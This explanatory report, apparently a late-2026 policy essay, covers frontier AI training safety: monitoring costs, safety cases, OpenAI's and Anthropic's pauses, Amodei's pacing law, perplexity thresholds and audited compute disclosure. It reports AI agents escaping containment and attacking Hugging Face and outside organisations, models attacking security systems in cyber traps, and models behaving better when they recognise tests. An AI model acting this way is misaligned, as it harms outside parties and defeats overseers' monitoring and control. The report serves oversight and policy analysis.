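This adds 12 per cent to the run. At $3 per chip-hour and 1.5 kW per chip, the extra computing costs about $25 million and uses 12 GWh of electricity. A 29-day run would take three to four days longer on the same 100,000 chips.

The cost should depend heavily on how often the small detectors trigger the larger systems. A developer could save computing by making the detectors less sensitive, at the risk of missing a dangerous action. If the detectors are too sensitive, the larger systems spend time checking harmless activity and staff may have to stop runs unnecessarily. Each hour that a 100,000-chip run is paused costs $300,000, so a tired team has a financial reason to assume that an alarm is false.

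OpenAI now monitors its frontier models in most settings, including their use by customers. OpenAI's computing drew 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, about half of it for inference. If monitoring took 20 per cent of inference computing in every setting, it would draw about 190 MW, more than the 150 MW drawn by the example cluster. Monitoring for customers may well need less computing than monitoring for research, but a safer model can still use more electricity than a less safe one. An energy report that gave only total electricity use would therefore make the more careful developer look more wasteful.

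### What a safety case would have to show

Long before this episode, safety engineers used safety cases to decide whether a dangerous activity should go ahead. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already extended the idea to decisions about developing a model, including training it.

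OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier RL run. It treats a full safety case as an "aspirational north star", because new abilities make AI models harder to analyse than aircraft or nuclear plants.

*Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (Austin Long, 2026) describes the engineering method. The designer first draws a boundary around the system to settle which parts of the world they are responsible for. They then state the conditions in which the system will operate, estimate how likely and severe the possible harms are, and gather evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable. This work continues from the start of development until the system is out of use.

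For a training run, the boundary would have to include the model, its tools, the graders, the monitors and the cluster. If it included only the model and the sandbox, nobody would have to examine a shared service that connects the sandbox to other machines. Using OpenAI's guidelines, a company might then have to support claims such as these:

| Claim | Evidence | Finding that should stop the run |
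|---|---|---|
| The training tasks do not reward harmful shortcuts | Reviews of data, graders and earlier runs | The model scores well by cheating |
| The model behaves as well in training as in tests | Stress tests; checks on whether it can tell that it is being tested | It behaves better when it recognises a test |
| It cannot reach outside systems | Repeated attempts by strong models to break out | A test model gets out |
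| Staff will notice an attempt and stop it in time | Drills that measure the delay from alarm to halt | The halt takes hours |
| Outsiders cannot steal the parameters | Encryption, access records and simulated theft | A tester copies the parameters |

Test results alone are weak support for the second claim. OpenAI built traps into simulated cybersecurity tasks to find out whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56 per cent of the tests, while Astra never did. This is a large improvement, but a run of clean results cannot establish that an event is extremely rare. If a model passes 1,000 independent tests without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence:

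(1 − 0.003)^1000 ≈ 0.05

At a rate of 0.3 per cent, 20 million attempts would produce 60,000 failures. The real number should be much lower, because ordinary training tasks offer far less temptation than these traps. But the tests can't show how much lower, so the safety case also needs containment and monitoring.

Multiple safeguards help most when they fail for different reasons. After the September incident, OpenAI added blocks in two layers, either of which should prevent the same kind of access. If each failed once in 1,000 attempts and the failures were independent, both would fail together once in a million attempts, but the second layer would add almost no protection if a single mistaken setting could disable both. An assessor would therefore need to know how the layers depend on one another, in addition to having a list of them.

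The model also changes during the run, so a safety argument that was sound at the start may fail once the model has learned to program better or to recognise a test. Good behaviour does not reliably carry over between versions; GPT-6.1 Astra, for example, was less honest than GPT-6 Astra. A safety case for training would therefore need fixed points at which staff retest the model and either renew the case or stop the run.

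Long doubts that the method can work for advanced AI yet. He argues that anyone who applies it soon runs into unsolved scientific questions about how intelligent systems behave. The usual method also focuses more on intended use than on hostile use, whereas an agent in training may itself work against the safeguards. These problems are a good reason to distrust a confident safety case, but a weaker reason not to write one, because a company that cannot support a claim in the table has learned something important before it starts the run.

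### Who judges the evidence

Under OpenAI's guidelines, the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist approve the case for a run. Staff should also imagine beforehand how the run might go wrong and record their objections. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may review the company's decisions on whether the safeguards are adequate, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board can oversee those decisions.

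Mowshowitz would give more people a veto, including the board and members of the technical staff, so that it is not held by only one level of management. He also wants OpenAI to count a model's attempt to do harm as an incident even if safeguards prevented it. That seems right for a training run, because even a blocked attempt is evidence that the model is not aligned, and the next version may be better at it. Mowshowitz considers the full list far better than current practice, though still not enough for a sufficiently advanced model.

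Everyone in this chain works for OpenAI or sits on its foundation's board. Albergotti reports that three outside investigators spent a total of only six days on the company's premises investigating the July attack. AISI receives models before release under voluntary agreements, and its access may not be secure. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* mentions reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until after an American review. Even when access works well, a test shortly before release comes too late to inform the decision to train the model.

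AISI does not want to impose requirements on developers. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the UK House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, goes further. It was published in November, on the same day as OpenAI's account of its new procedures. The gaps in regulation it lists include independent verification of safety claims, controls on training and internal use, and a power to stop.

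Florida's attorney general asked a court for an emergency order to halt the development of ChatGPT until third parties had approved its safeguards. OpenAI answered that it was open to working with states on policies for the whole industry. A judge can act faster than a legislature, but would have to weigh technical evidence that even OpenAI's staff find hard to interpret.

### Restraint by one company

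OpenAI deserves some credit. It delayed its largest run, accepted a lasting increase in computing costs and gave up a model that it could have sold. It also did not always wait for an accident before acting. In August 2026, before Astra had attacked anyone, OpenAI restricted work on the model because it might have crossed a capability threshold that the company had named in advance in its Preparedness Framework, which dates from December 2023.

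The broader pauses, however, followed incidents. According to Exame, OpenAI has acknowledged that it should have reacted sooner to containment failures. By late October, it had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. People outside OpenAI therefore bore some of the consequences of its inadequate earlier safeguards.

Sean Heelan, whom Mowshowitz quotes, objects that OpenAI first assumes RL training must take place and then tries to minimize incidents. He would let a company train only if it can guarantee that its models will not interfere with other people's systems, and would leave the company to work out how. Mowshowitz would tolerate some expected damage if it were limited and OpenAI paid for it, but not if it could be catastrophic. Most industries follow Heelan's rule towards their neighbours. Taken literally, though, it might rule out any RL training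 with tools, because no test can guarantee a failure rate of zero.

OpenAI also set the conditions for resuming and could change them at any time. The August criteria mostly described work to be done, such as stronger isolation and wider monitoring. They did not publicly specify a result that would have kept the largest run on hold, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI restarted on 28 August because the evidence was good enough or because it did not want to wait longer.

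Competition makes it harder for AI developers to wait. In August, PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasted OpenAI's slowdown with Meta's acceleration. Anthropic paused some of its own work in 2026, but its new Opus 5.5 put it in a strong position when OpenAI gave up GPT-6.1 Astra. Mowshowitz hoped that Anthropic would use this lead to hold back its next large models until the end of the year, unless a competitor caught up. Because of legal concerns, he did not ask Anthropic to promise this publicly.

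OpenAI says that its pause put it at a competitive disadvantage and that a company that holds back alone can fall behind. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes the company's response, a set of common limits, measured partly by perplexity, at which every developer would have to show that its safeguards work before continuing. The proposal does not yet specify the first limit or what a developer would have to do to pass it.

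## Anthropic's delayed training run and the proposed limits on pace

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and competes closely with OpenAI, also postponed the pretraining of its next model from November to January. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the delay on 30 November 2026 in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He also asked for a law that would let the government block dangerous training runs and would require frontier developers to wait before using a new model to build the next one. Later that day, OpenAI's leaders called for a different kind of limit, based partly on how well a model predicts text.

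### What Anthropic delayed

The delay will last at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that Anthropic mainly needed time to protect the new model's parameters and improve its alignment, and that no safety incident prompted the decision. The Straits Times reports in *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* that Anthropic will wait longer if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

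UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from improving its models' capabilities to alignment, security and monitoring, and is moving more than 100 others. It now trains sensitive models on isolated clusters, which makes their parameters harder to steal. The company says it has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, but that number is hard to judge without knowing how many were serious.

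After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for capabilities research, meaning work intended to make future models more capable. Research on safety, alignment and security is exempt. Amodei calls the wait an experiment and may lengthen it. Anthropic has also stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public until it gets better at detecting misuse.

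Much of the company's other work continues. Amodei acknowledges that smaller research projects will make up for some, but not all, of the lost time. As with OpenAI's pauses, the chips can do other work in the meantime, so the delay probably saves little electricity.

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, the internal rules on which safeguards its models need, and dropped its pledge to pause development if those safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In June, Anthropic offered to slow down only if every rival did the same, according to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a Tech Trenches blog post critical of the company.

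That summer, Anthropic nevertheless paused RL training in its higher-risk environments for several weeks. It also halted cybersecurity evaluations by outsiders, as it disclosed on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. The summer pause and the November delay show that Anthropic will sometimes hold back while its competitors continue. Neither restores the pledge it dropped in February, so it remains free to decide differently next time.

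### Recursive self-improvement as a reason to slow down

Amodei first called for a slower pace in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which links to the employee letter *Pacing the Frontier*. He wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI models were helping to build their successors. A model that is good at writing software and running experiments shortens the time needed to build the next model, which can then shorten it further, a process called recursive self-improvement. If capabilities grow this way while safety research still depends on slower human work, developers may build models they cannot understand or control.

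His other reason was the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The attack did little economic damage, but he feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents, no better aligned, could take over much of the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers). He estimated that this could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He added that similar, less severe incidents had happened at other companies, including his own.

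Amodei thinks the 2023 calls to pause AI made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about deception or loss of control. Current models can do enough damage, and behave badly in enough interesting ways, to be worth studying. He believes an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if developers use the time for alignment.

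Staff from METR, the non-profit that helped investigate OpenAI's safeguards, worked inside Anthropic from August to October and gathered some evidence on how much AI speeds up AI research. They concluded that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks (range 1.3 to 3 times), and that about 80 per cent of the speed-up probably came from Anthropic's own use of AI. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic removed from the published version most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

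The finding supports Amodei's claim that the loop has begun, but it covers only one company, and METR attributes most of the gain to AI assisting researchers rather than working alone. Amodei treats recursive self-improvement as a spectrum. At one end, a model writes code for filtering training data, which AI companies have done for years. At the other, which he calls "full RSI", models build their own successors without human intervention or understanding. He says AI cannot do this yet but may be able to soon, and that no company should try it.

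### Five principles for a law

The November essay sets out five principles for federal legislation. Anthropic already follows a weaker, voluntary version of most of them:

| Principle | What the law would require | What Anthropic does now |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | An assessment each time a company starts training a new frontier model or using one internally; public disclosure of serious incidents | Assesses the risks of internal training and use |
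| Testing and auditing | Tests by government agencies or licensed outsiders | Voluntary testing |
| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders with roughly the same access as employees | Works with evaluators, including METR |
| Speed limit | A wait of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model helps to improve future ones | Waits 14 days |
| Pacing the frontier | Power to block training or use above set capability levels if safeguards have not kept up | Delayed one pretraining run by at least six weeks |

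The government could therefore stop a training run for either of two reasons. Under the testing principle, it could block a release, a training run or internal use that posed "an unacceptable risk to the public". Amodei wants officials to follow a defined administrative procedure, so that they cannot decide arbitrarily or in secret. Under the pacing principle, it could block a model that reached certain capability thresholds before the company had improved its safety and security to match.

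These powers go well beyond the laws in force. The EU requires notice of a large training run, and the American state laws require nothing before training starts. Under Amodei's outline, a company would have to assess the risks at the start, and an agency could then intervene. Because there would be no model to test yet, the agency would have to rely on forecasts from smaller models, or test the model at intervals during training and be ready to stop the run.

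The blocking power would also need clear criteria, because companies and officials will often disagree about how dangerous a model is. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Lifland (2026), a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, considers such disputes unavoidable while the science of risk assessment is so immature. He still supports the power because he does not trust companies to weigh the public's interests against their own.

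Amodei writes that federal law should mainly be a minimum that states can exceed (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Companies that complied would still be liable for harm caused by their carelessness. He also supports tighter export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, and an end to China's remote access to data centres, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). He thinks a bigger lead over China would give American companies time to be careful.

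Anthropic had asked Congress for much less a few weeks earlier. Tech Trenches describes a leaked 37-page draft bill that the company had been promoting. Under the draft, only the Commerce Department could have asked a court to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. It would also have overridden state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reports. An Anthropic policy lead said soon after the leak that the company would revise the part on state laws. The November essay may reflect a real change of mind, but Anthropic has not yet published a bill that reflects that change.

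### How much a waiting period would slow research

Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod, which keeps the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor from running out of control. The wait would give people time to study each new model before it helped build the next one.

The effect depends on how long a company takes to get from one model to the next, and on what it can do during the wait. Suppose that a new model appears every four months, or 120 days, and that no other work fills the wait:

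14 ÷ 120 ≈ 12%

75 ÷ 120 ≈ 63%

Anthropic's rule would then lengthen the cycle by about 12 per cent, and a wait in the middle of Amodei's range would lengthen it by about 63 per cent. But research would not stop, because staff could continue working with the previous model.

METR's findings allow a rough estimate of what they could still get done. If Anthropic's models now improve twice as fast as before, and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, they would improve about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI. That is 60 per cent of the current speed. The last column of this table assumes that research continues at that speed during the wait:

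| Wait | Cycle if all research stops | Models per year | Cycle if research continues at 60% speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 120 days | 3.0 | 120 days |
| 14 days | 134 days (+12%) | 2.7 | 126 days (+5%) |
| 60 days | 180 days (+50%) | 2.0 | 144 days (+20%) |
| 75 days | 195 days (+63%) | 1.9 | 150 days (+25%) |
| 90 days | 210 days (+75%) | 1.7 | 156 days (+30%) |

Even the last column probably overstates the current effect, since it assumes that researchers use no AI while they wait. The effect would grow as AI took over more of the research. If AI systems did all of it and could produce a successor in 30 days, a 75-day wait would stretch the cycle to 105 days, three and a half times as long. The wait would also limit a company to about five generations of models a year, however fast the research became. With a 14-day wait, the limit would be 26, which would do little to slow fast AI-run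 research.

Lifland's group modelled the same measures in more detail. In its model, a wait of 60 to 90 days, starting in January 2027, delayed the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. The 14-day wait delayed the first by about two weeks and the second by about four. These figures are medians of very wide ranges, and they depend on the group's assumptions about how fast AI progress will speed up further progress.

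The group also assumed that the wait would apply to every small improvement. Amodei would apply it only to models with "significantly greater capabilities". A company could try to avoid the wait by making many modest updates. To keep small gains from adding up unnoticed, a regulator would have to compare each new model with the last one that had completed its wait.

In the same modelling, Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay put off dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low. The company's other research continues during the delay, so it loses little time overall. Security is the better argument for the delay, because if thieves are likely to want the new model's parameters, Anthropic should have its defences ready before they exist.

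### OpenAI's proposal to measure progress by perplexity

OpenAI would set limits on the models themselves. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that all developers measure progress by perplexity. To calculate it, a developer gives the model text that was not in its training data and records how much probability the model assigned to each token that actually came next:

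PPL = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln p)

N is the number of tokens and p is the probability the model gave to each correct one. Suppose a model reads a passage of four tokens and gives the correct ones probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.8. The natural logarithms of these probabilities add up to about −3.0. Dividing by four and reversing the sign gives a log-perplexity of 0.75, which is the loss used in the scaling laws. The perplexity is exp(0.75), or about 2.1. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing between about 2.1 equally likely tokens.

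OpenAI published its own scores on text drawn from its internal software code. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) and Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits, Warns Of Major Breakthroughs* list the main ones. The perplexities below assume that OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual:

| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What OpenAI observed or expects |
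|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.69 | GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation |
| 0.91 | 2.48 | GPT-4 could usefully reason step by step |
| Below 0.80 | Below 2.23 | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| 0.76 | 2.14 | Answers to open mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | Further such abilities, which OpenAI cannot yet name |

Pachocki wants developers to agree on a limit and not cross it until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which another system checks a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Further limits would follow. He sees some urgency because AI could bring a wave of basic advances in pretraining "as soon as 2027", and he doubts monitoring would improve as quickly.

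Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, took up the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They would limit how much smarter than people an AI system may become, and relax the limit over time. They argue that people could lose control of even a perfectly aligned system. They also want developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold, starting with evidence that they can monitor their models. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI would use perplexity alongside other evaluations to set those thresholds.

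Perplexity has an advantage over a compute threshold because it also reflects improvements in training methods. Kaplan's scaling law implies that lowering the loss from 0.76 to 0.70 would take about 4.6 times the training compute if methods stayed the same, though this is a rough estimate because Kaplan's team measured the law on other text. A company that found a better method could reach 0.70 with less compute and might stay below a compute threshold, but its perplexity would show the improvement. Developers can also measure loss throughout a pretraining run, so they could stop a run as it approached an agreed limit.

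Pachocki concedes several weaknesses. Developers test their models on different text and train them on different data. Perplexity does not correspond neatly to performance on particular tasks, and nobody knows the lowest value a model could reach. Step-by-step reasoning also makes a model more capable without lowering its perplexity.

Log-perplexity is hard to compare between companies, even on the same text, because they divide text into tokens differently. The model in the example assigned the passage a probability of 0.05. If another company's model assigned it the same probability but divided it into three longer tokens, its log-perplexity would be 1.0 instead of 0.75. That difference is larger than the one between GPT-3.5 and the model that began solving open mathematical problems. Calculating the measure per character instead of per token would solve this problem, but the companies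 would still need a common test text that none of them had trained on.

Mowshowitz objects in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that perplexity misses at least half the picture because it covers only pretraining. On OpenAI's graph, GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4, despite almost three years of progress in reasoning and later training between them. A limit based on perplexity alone would have missed almost all of that progress. It would also encourage companies to move chips from pretraining to RL training, the stage during which OpenAI's agents escaped. OpenAI's plan to use other evaluations as well is therefore essential, but the company has not explained how they would count.

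Other companies have not readily agreed. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that researchers at Google DeepMind said a low perplexity score does not prove that a model is accurate, and that Microsoft's AI chief said scores from different laboratories are not directly comparable. In *People must remain in control of the future*, the education technology writer Stephen Downes (2026) called OpenAI's two principles "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits".

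Downes is right that OpenAI's principles do not yet restrict anyone, because the company has not proposed a first limit. But OpenAI gave competitors useful information by publishing its scores, and companies need a common measure before they can set a common limit. They may also need the government's help to agree on a limit. Amodei noted in September that some forms of coordination between competitors are legally difficult without that help.

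### Stricter alternatives

Several critics think both companies are asking for too little. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Ro Khanna, another Democrat, planned a bill to ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist and to add criminal penalties, according to Stan's *Civilizational extinction risk* (2026).

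Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown with China. If China refused, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without falling behind. He would also rather cap the computing power companies use for AI research than decide case by case whether safeguards have kept up with capabilities. A cap would slow research without requiring regulators to judge safety arguments.

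Amodei considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He fears authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, expects great benefits from the technology, and believes developers can make it safe. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Mowshowitz replies that Amodei does not explain why he thinks Anthropic can build it safely, or how the company would notice if it could not. He also asks whether Amodei would support a pause that included China.

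Much of this disagreement is about how long alignment research will take. Amodei hopes that a year or two would make a large difference, while Lifland expects that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If a 75-day wait delayed each generation by the full 75 days and Chinese companies kept up their pace, that lead would disappear after two to five generations. With a delay of 30 days per generation, as in the table's last column, it would last 6 to 12 generations. A slowdown in the United States alone could therefore provide the time Amodei wants, but not the many years Lifland thinks are necessary.

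Amodei's other principles may also be weaker in practice than they sound. Mowshowitz worries that companies could satisfy a requirement for risk assessments with documents that reveal little. He says Anthropic already wrote one framework to comply with California's law while keeping its own policy for real decisions. He also thinks companies have given embedded evaluators less than the promised employee-like access, partly to protect trade secrets.

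### Competitors and the regulator

Like OpenAI, Anthropic risks falling behind while it waits. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) notes that Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race between American companies that are rarely more than a few months apart.

Amodei replies that good practice can spread through competition. Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of its safety practices attracted them, and he says those companies then become much more interested in them. This may work for practices that help to recruit staff. OpenAI, for example, soon matched Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators. Competition is less likely to spread long delays, because a long delay reduces a company's lead, and Amodei accepts that voluntary action is not enough.

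RogerDearnaley, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, defends Anthropic's refusal to stop alone. If Anthropic believes AI has an 80 per cent chance of going well in its hands and only 60 per cent in a rival's, dropping out would make the world less safe. The reasoning is valid, but any laboratory can use it. If OpenAI's leaders believe the reverse, at least one of the two companies will be wrong, but both will keep going.

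Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, thinks a law would create a different danger. He complains, in a quote published by Freedom Bunker, that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not at all about aligning the officials who could shut it down. Large companies could also help write the rules and keep newcomers out. Tech Trenches adds that Anthropic, which had just raised $81 billion by selling shares, can afford tests and evaluators more easily than a smaller laboratory.

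Amodei's call for a defined procedure partly answers the first concern, although a procedure would not stop a government from appointing officials who favour a particular company. The concern about newcomers applies more to some of his principles than to others. Testing and evaluators cost a small company relatively more, though one that trains at the frontier already spends hundreds of millions of dollars on computing. The waiting period could burden the leader most if the law measured "significantly greater capabilities" against the best existing model, because a laboratory that was still catching up would not have to wait.

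### Checking a company's own calendar

Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining begins. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, Archimedes, asks whether the company had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. If so, the delay would be part of the normal cycle.

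Anthropic's prospectus is the best public evidence of the delay. In it, the company told investors on 26 October that it had "recently" decided to delay pretraining a new base model "for more than a month" to protect its parameters against theft. The delay was therefore already public when Anthropic announced it on 30 November, 11 days after its shares began trading. A company can face legal action for false statements in a prospectus, which makes it more likely that the delay is real, although Tech Trenches sees a habit of issuing warnings close to product launches and fundraising. The prospectus does not show how much computing Anthropic moved to other work.

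Jacob Young, replying to Archimedes, expects that an employee would expose a fake pause. That threat probably deters an outright lie, but it is less useful against a generous interpretation of Anthropic's rules, such as the exemption for safety work during the 14-day wait. For example, a better method for finding errors in a model's reasoning can make the next model both safer and more capable, and Anthropic decides whether that research counts as safety work.

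An embedded evaluator could check the 14 days against records of which jobs used the new model. The pretraining delay is harder to check, because chips reserved for one run can do other capabilities research in the meantime. An evaluator would need to see how Anthropic allocated all its computing power before and during the delay.

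## A proposal for audited disclosure of how AI companies use their computing

In November 2026, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean proposed that AI companies publish how they divide their computing among customers, research and other uses, and that independent auditors check the figures. They call this "Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures". They also want the companies to use a much smaller share of their computing for capabilities research. The AI Futures Project published the proposal, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), on its blog.

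Legal thresholds such as the EU's cover the training of individual models. Larsen and Dean propose counting everything a company's chips do, including the experiments and unreleased models that take up most research spending. If a company delayed a training run, an auditor could then see whether the chips it held back went to customers or to other capabilities research. Larsen and Dean published quickly because they consider the matter urgent, and they write that they are "not very confident in any given detail".

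### From the log to the published figures

Each company would keep a database of every job on its chips, with the type of chip and the number of chip-hours. The proposal's website lists further details to record (Dean and Larsen, 2026). For a research job, these include the owner, the code and the datasets. For customer use, they include the account, the model, the number of tokens and whether the company later trains on the exchange. The company would also keep the text of the exchange, unless the customer's "zero data retention" contract forbids it.

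The log also has to link jobs to one another, because AI agents now start many of them. Suppose an engineer asks an agent to improve a coding model, and the agent writes a program and launches a training experiment. The log would record which agent started the experiment and any further jobs the experiment started. An auditor could then count the computing used to run the agent as capabilities research too.

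Next, the company converts all the chip-hours into H100-equivalents and classifies the jobs. Here is a small made-up log, which uses the relative speeds of Blackwell chips and A100s from earlier sections:

| Job | Chip-hours | H100s per chip | H100-hours | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training a coding model | 100,000 on Blackwell chips | 2.3 | 230,000 | Capabilities research |
| The agent that launched it | 10,000 on H100s | 1 | 10,000 | Capabilities research |
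| Answering customers | 90,000 on H100s | 1 | 90,000 | Serving customers |
| Checking for misuse | 60,000 on A100s | 1/3 | 20,000 | Safeguards |

Capabilities research takes 240,000 of the 350,000 H100-hours, or 69 per cent. Without the conversion, it would appear to take only 42 per cent. No single conversion ratio is right for every job. The H200's faster memory, for example, helps more with generating text than with most training. A company could pick the ratios that made its capabilities research look smallest, so Larsen and Dean want it to publish the ratios it uses.

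AI systems and people would work together to classify the jobs. Capabilities research includes running experiments to improve algorithms or data, generating or filtering training data, training more capable models, and using models internally for any of these purposes. Chips that are spare, broken or not yet in service count as idle.

The company would then publish the shares, perhaps every two weeks, along with its method, the discrepancies that the auditor could not resolve and an estimated error rate. It would also describe a random sample of projects that it had classified as non-capabilities research. The authors suggest about 30, with larger projects more likely to appear. If a tenth of the computing in that category were really capabilities research, the chance that the sample would include at least one such project is:

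1 − 0.9^30 ≈ 96%

If only 2 per cent were mislabelled, the chance would be 45 per cent. However, a reader can spot a false label in the sample only if the description is detailed enough, and the company writes the description.

### One million chips under a cap

Larsen and Dean illustrate the second part of their proposal with two imaginary disclosures. Neither describes a real company. The last column applies the change to a fleet of one million H100-equivalents:

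| Use | Without a cap | With a cap | Change in chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% | −450,000 |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% | +320,000 |
| Customer exchanges used in training | 2% | 1% | −10,000 |
| Safeguards against misuse | 4% | 11% | +70,000 |
| Non-capabilities research | 4% | 11% | +70,000 |
| Idle | 7% | 7% | 0 |

The authors also count the exchanges used in training towards capabilities, which brings the totals to 66 and 20 per cent.

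A million is a realistic size for a frontier developer's fleet. OpenAI had more than that at the end of 2025, and ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* compares 1.2 million with Anthropic's computing. The starting share of 64 per cent may be high for some companies, since research and training used roughly half of OpenAI's computing in 2025 and about 60 per cent of Anthropic's computing budget.

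The company could complete the example run of 10^26 FLOP in four and a half days with 640,000 chips, or in 15 days with 190,000. With the smaller number, it could still train very large models, but it would have to give up many of the experiments that lead to better ones.

The company could also earn $8.4 billion a year by renting the 320,000 chips that move to customers at $3 an hour, if there were enough demand. A sudden increase in supply from several companies would push prices down. The million chips would draw about 1.5 GW with or without the cap, so the cap would not help people who live near a gas plant like the one at Southaven.

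A fixed percentage also allows research to grow with the fleet. If the fleet grows 2.5 times a year, the time it takes for capabilities research to regain its old size is:

ln(640,000 ÷ 190,000) ÷ ln 2.5 ≈ 1.33 years, or 16 months

Many fleets may grow faster than that. The world's total AI chip capacity has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022, according to Mreža's *Globalni kapacitet AI-ja udvostručuje se svakih sedam mjeseci*. At that rate, the company would be back to 640,000 research chips in about 12 months.

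The cap would still leave the company's research about a year behind in computing, because without it the company would have had 2.1 million research chips by then. But a government that wanted to hold research at 190,000 chips would have to keep lowering the percentage. With growth of 2.5 times a year, the cap would need to fall from 19 per cent to 7.6 per cent after one year and about 3 per cent after two.

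### How much delay a cap would buy

Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a cap of 15 per cent, starting in January 2027, would delay the "intelligence explosion" by a year. They use the term for the point at which recursive self-improvement makes capabilities rise sharply. This cap is stricter than the one in the example and would start within weeks. The estimate also depends on how much losing computing would slow research and how soon the explosion would otherwise come.

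Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that allows a rough check:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If research computing falls from 64 to 15 per cent of the fleet and labour stays the same, progress continues at about half its former speed:

(15 ÷ 64)^0.45 ≈ 0.52

Work that would have taken 13 months then takes 25 months, so the one-year estimate is consistent with an intelligence explosion that would otherwise begin in early 2028.

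Labour would probably not stay the same, though, because AI agents do a growing part of the research and run on the chips that the cap covers. If all labour shrank in proportion to the computing, progress would fall to 23 per cent of its former speed, and the same 13 months of work would take more than four and a half years. Human researchers would keep working and choose their experiments more carefully, so the true effect should be somewhere between these two results. The formula is only a simple model, but it suggests that the claim of a year is not exaggerated.

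Tadepalli argues that computing has contributed more to recent progress than METR's study of Anthropic implies. When a company's researchers become more productive, the company has a reason to buy them more chips. After accounting for this, Tadepalli estimates AI's share of the acceleration at below 50 per cent, well under METR's estimate. If he is right, a cap on computing should slow research more than METR's figures suggest.

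In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, Lifland and Dean (2026) judge caps on AI R&D compute to be about as good as waiting periods for new models, or slightly better. They would combine the two, because a cap takes effect at once while a waiting period has more influence later.

Larsen and Dean expect that a one-year delay would most likely fail to prevent AI systems from taking control, and they want governments to use the year to set up something more durable.

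### What the United States would give up

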